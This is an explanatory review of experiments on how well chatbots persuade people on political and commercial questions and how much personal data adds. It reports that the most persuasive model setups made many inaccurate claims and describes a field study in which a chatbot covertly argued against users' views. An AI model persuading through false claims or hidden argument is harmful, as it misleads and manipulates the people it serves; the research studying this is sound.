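A much larger project found a smaller effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Models without personal data moved attitudes by 8.5 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

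The researchers randomly varied whether the model used personal data, which they supplied in three ways:

- **Prompt:** The model received the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it.
- **Fine-tuning:** The researchers trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the same information and nine further items, such as age, party, ideology and trust in AI. Unlike the personalised model in *PRISM-X*, these models had no parameters that represented an individual.
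- **Personalised reward model:** A reward model used the same personal data to predict which response would change the person's attitude, not which one they would prefer, and picked the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn.

Across all three methods, personal data increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of the effect without it. The estimates with a reward model ranged from 0.35 to 0.94 points, and the estimate for fine-tuning alone was 0.02. These estimates are too imprecise to rank the methods.

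The next table compares personal data with other ways of making a model more persuasive. Each unit, which the researchers call a percentage point, is a hundredth of the attitude scale, not one person in a hundred.

| Change | Extra shift in attitude | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, all methods | +0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Reward model for persuasion, open-weight models | +2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
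| Reward model for persuasion, commercial models | +0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open-weight models | +0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
| Instruction to argue with facts | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Instruction to appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | −1.23 to −0.33 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |

The baseline for both instructions is a simple request to be as persuasive as possible. The largest difference came from OpenAI's own training. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes 3.50 points more than an August 2024 version thought to be the same size.

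Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training and prompting matter more than personalisation. Their conclusion clearly holds for the instruction to use facts and for the reward model in open-weight models. But in commercial models, the reward model's gain of 0.63 points is not clearly larger than the 0.43 points from personal data.

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more attitude change, so using personal data had about the same effect as one and a half extra claims. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

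The gain from personal data also depends on how differently people respond to the same argument. Suppose one argument moves half the audience by 9 points and the other half by 8, while a second argument does the reverse. Using either argument for everyone moves people by 8.5 points on average. A model that picks the better argument for each person moves them by 9, so even perfect matching adds only half a point.

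Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories in which people respond to arguments in similar ways. But the models may have failed to find the best argument for each person. Or participants may have revealed most of what mattered during the conversation, as they probably did in the DeepMind trial, so the model without personal data could adapt as well.

### Finding a message persuasive

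*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence for personalised persuasion. In seven studies with a total of 1,788 participants, GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals to match a psychological trait. One prompt asked for an iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". People who scored high on extraversion or openness generally preferred the messages written for those traits, but the studies found no such effect for agreeableness. Of the 33 effects tested, 20 were significant.

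Most of these tests measured what people thought of the message, with statements such as "This is a persuasive ad". A lifelong supporter of climate action may find a speech very persuasive without changing their view, while an opponent may dislike the speech but remember one statistic and become slightly less opposed. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that favorable opinions of a message often accompany attitude change, but improving those opinions does not necessarily change attitudes.

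Matz and colleagues found weaker results when they asked how much people would spend. In a preregistered study, 320 people each saw one iPhone ad and one politician's speech about climate change. They rated messages that matched their personality or politics as more effective, but matching had no significant effect on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

The final study compared personalised ads with generic ones by asking participants how much they would pay, without requiring them to buy anything. People who first saw an ad for a weekend in Rome written for their most distinctive trait said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic ad (95% interval about $5 to $230). A similar test with Nike trainers found no significant difference.

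| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of a message | The person finds it convincing | Their view may not have changed |
| Stated willingness to pay or donate | The message affects their intentions | They may not follow through |
| Attitude after a conversation, compared with a control group | The conversation changed views | The change may fade or never affect behaviour |
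| Observed action, such as signing a petition | The message changed what people did | Their underlying view may be the same |

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour because earlier research had found that effects on one do not always match effects on the other. Willingness to follow personal advice is a separate measure, and Akbulut and colleagues found that it was initially lower with personalised chatbots.

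### Why the results differ

The debates used demographics, the advertising studies used personality or political outlook, and the largest experiments used each person's own explanation of their view. The project that used these explanations found a small effect, even though they seem the most useful data for choosing an argument. Richer data is also harder to use. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it tended to write one sentence for each trait instead of a coherent message.

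The studies' main comparisons also make the benefit of matching look larger than it would be in practice. Most of the studies compared messages that suited a person's traits with messages that did not, and only the final study included generic ads. If a matched ad scores 5.5, a generic one 5 and a mismatched one 4.5, the matched ad beats the mismatched one by a full point, but an advertiser who replaces the generic ad with the matched one gains only half a point.

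Sample size matters even more. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 with personal data moved opinions 0.36 points further than a human did on a scale from 1 to 5, which equals 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with an interval from 3 to 15. GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it took part in only 150 debates each, so the standard error of the difference between them would be about 3.5 points. The difference would have to be about 7 points to be significant, which is 16 times the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found. If the true effect is that small, an experiment of this size will usually miss it, and will greatly overestimate it whenever the result is significant.

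Two other projects that measured attitudes found no clear benefit from tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defend an earlier experiment in which tailoring messages to demographics did not help. They add that better models or methods might find an effect, so their result may be a lower bound.

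The best current estimate is therefore that personal data makes a model slightly more persuasive on political questions. The debate experiment is consistent with this, because its interval for the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 includes very small effects.

### A small effect on a large audience

Suppose that ten million people talk to a persuasive chatbot, and that their attitudes are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If personal data moves everyone an extra 0.43 points, it takes 0.43% of them across the midpoint:

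10,000,000 × 0.0043 = 43,000 people

The ends of the 95% interval give 22,000 and 64,000. A shift of any of these sizes could decide a close election. By the same calculation, a conversation without any personal data would move 850,000 people across the midpoint, so most of the danger would come from the persuasive chatbot.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Everyone has the conversation.** If only 1% do, personal data moves 430 people across the midpoint.
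- **Many people are near the midpoint.** On a polarised issue, fewer people are close enough to cross it.
- **The change lasts.** A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect. If the part due to personal data fades at the same rate, 43,000 becomes 15,000 to 18,000.
- **Attitudes become votes.** Some people will not vote, and an opposing campaign may use the same method.

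A field experiment suggests that the assumption about conversations is the least realistic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue against their user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

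Over eight weeks, the covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. In a hypothetical vote, the covert arguments would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points. Although the researchers tried to steer people towards economic topics, 40% of those assigned to the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income.

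The effect was small partly because the covert arguments were rare. Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments also moved the people they reached by only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing mention is less persuasive than a full discussion. Participants rated the covert chatbot as more biased than an ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

This experiment comes closest to persuasion by an assistant that already has data about its user. Participants who used another chatbot provided a document that chatbot had written to carry over their preferences and instructions. But the researchers collected these documents in every group, so the experiment cannot show whether the documents made the covert arguments more effective. Researchers could test this by withholding the documents from the assistant for a random half of the participants, but they would probably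 need far more than 3,160 people, because personal data is likely to change an already small effect only slightly.
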